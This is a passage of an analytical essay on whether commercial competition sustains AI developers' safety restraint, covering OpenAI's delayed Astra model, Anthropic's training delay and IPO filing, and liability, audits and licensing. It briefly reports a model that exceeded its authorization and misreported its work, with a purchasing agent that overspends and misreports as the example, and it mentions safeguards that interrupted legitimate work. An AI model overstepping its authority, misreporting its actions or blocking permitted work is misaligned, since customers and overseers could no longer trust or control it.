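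OpenAI's decision is the most informative about customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that honesty was one of the areas where the model failed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Those faults would bother paying customers as well as safety researchers. A purchasing agent that exceeds its budget and then misreports what it bought is a bad product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to wait.

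Nothing in this case suggests that customers wanted a model that understood less. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and presented it as its most capable model for complex professional projects. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that it was also OpenAI's first public release rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI narrowed the deployment of this more capable model by adding monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests.

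OpenAI also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, while it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Sol line differs from Astra more in price than in breadth. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra and scores less than half a percent below it on one programming test. It handles agent tasks with many steps and has the same "critical" rating for hacking risk. A customer who chooses Sol still gets most of Astra's ability, very probably including the knowledge of power that comes with general training.

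OpenAI's pause in training followed a similar pattern. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. This limited what the models could reach during training, but OpenAI kept making them more capable.

Anthropic's "Model 2" shows that a developer can withhold a model from customers without slowing development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. In its risk report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". A developer can still use a model it doesn't sell, for instance to help build the next one. The pressure to use the most capable systems may therefore be strongest inside the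 companies that make them, where customers' preferences don't matter.

Developers compete over how restrictive their products are. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted announcements that OpenAI and Anthropic made as both prepared to go public. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work. Anthropic advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Safety didn't suffer if the removed interruptions were all false alarms, but Anthropic evidently thought customers would see fewer restrictions as an improvement.

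### Anthropic's delay in November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. On 30 November, he announced that his company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

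Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that along with the delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also stopped using any newly trained, frontier-advancing model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days, except for safety work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The delay also loses more progress than it would have a year earlier. The independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as twelve weeks would have then.

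Anthropic delayed a model, and its competitors didn't visibly wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical post on a site that republishes commentary, reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will lose customers because of the delay, since the model would not be on sale yet even without it.

TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes two good objections to treating the delay as a sacrifice. The first is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can verify when training starts. In the repeated game, a promise that nobody can check gives rivals little reason to keep theirs. The second is that the products now earning money came out on time, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before Anthropic listed its shares. Anthropic had sacrificed more when it held Mythos back for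 four months. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but TechTrenches points out that funds tracking MSCI's global share indexes had to buy the stock that day because it was being added. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward restraint, and the post concludes only that the market didn't treat six weeks as a cost. Even that conclusion is about shareholders, who may care about regulation or the company's reputation, and is little evidence of which systems customers want.

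### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in the prospectus for its share offering, which said it had recently put off training a new model "for more than a month" to protect it against theft. The prospectus also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than a blog post would be that Anthropic thinks restraint has a commercial cost. It doesn't show how large that cost is, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong in a prospectus.

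Several other warnings explain where the cost comes from. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic doesn't count on the rest of the industry to adopt similar safety measures. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts Anthropic's agreements for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that comes to about $5.5 billion every six weeks. A delayed training run doesn't waste all of this, because the same computers can serve customers or run safety tests, but a company with commitments this large can't sustain lower sales for long.

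Refusing certain uses can also reduce sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that the dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection. These customers would be reacting to a conflict with the government, not necessarily to what Claude can or can't do.

Too little restraint is also costly. Anthropic may have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" if dangerous abilities are found after release. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes another warning, that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Sharing the damage weakens each company's reason to be careful. If an incident costs five similar companies $100 billion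 in total, the one that caused it loses only $20 billion. Each company also has reason to want rules that bind the other four.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that, beyond admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the industry does. The November delay is a small, partial exception. He also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. This is a strong incentive to build systems that are highly capable and autonomous in research, but not yet to build systems that plan around power over people. However, an AI system that helps run a research organisation would have to understand computing budgets and who controls them.

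Anthropic's owners are unusually free to accept lower profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for giving public shareholders no voice in running the company. That is a drawback for them, but it also means they can't vote to end a costly delay.

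This structure protects Anthropic much better from its shareholders than from its competitors. The founders' votes can't stop customers from leaving for a faster rival. The company also needs new capital from time to time, and David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, described the offering as a request to "fund a race to more autonomous AI". Bloomberg Law reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, despite the filing's long list of risks.

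### What could make restraint last

In all these cases, developers delayed or restricted broad models until they thought they could control them. None returned to narrower models because customers preferred them. This restraint can still greatly reduce the danger, but it is voluntary, so the companies can end it when they like. Four kinds of outside pressure might make it more durable.

*Liability* doesn't require anyone to approve a model in advance. In the game, it deters a developer from deploying a broad system if the average payment exceeds the advantage of doing so. That is plausible for a purchasing agent that cheats identifiable customers, but much less so for frontier developers, who could cause more damage than their assets would cover. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Developers also pay only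 after the harm occurs, which is too late for the outcomes Carlsmith worries about.

*Mandatory audits* would address the complaint that nobody can see a pause. Under the rules Amodei proposes, evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside AI companies, and government agencies or testers they license would examine commercial models. Audits alone don't change the payoffs. If auditors detect a violation half the time and the fine is 10, the average penalty is 5 and the workflow wins in the game. If they detect it a fifth of the time, the average penalty is 2 and the audits achieve very little. METR's review suggests that outsiders can learn a lot about a developer's pace, but METR had access by invitation, not under a mandate.

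On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, so it barely changes the payoffs in the game. It could still help in repeated play if the auditors publish enough for each company to see what the others are doing.

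*Licensing* is more direct because it bars developers from deploying a broad system until they meet certain conditions. Amodei wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have also improved. He also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new frontier model may help build the next one. If such rules bound every competitor, a cautious firm would no longer have to choose between 4 and 8.

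A regulator could regulate badly or serve the companies it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also feared that large developers would write rules that only they could afford to follow. Both risks are serious, and the second gives established developers a commercial motive to support licensing. But neither shows that voluntary restraint would survive competition.

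*Agreements between states* would cover the foreign rival that national law can't reach. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length while Chinese developers kept their pace, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a twelve-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, since American companies could keep using older models during the wait. Still, a purely national limit probably can't last indefinitely. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

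An agreement would need rules that each side could check. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre or confirm that a company had waited 90 days, but they would have great difficulty confirming that a model doesn't plan with an understanding of power. The proposals now under discussion therefore set rules for capability, security and speed, and a developer could satisfy all of them with an AI purchasing agent that models exactly how much each foundry depends on its customers.
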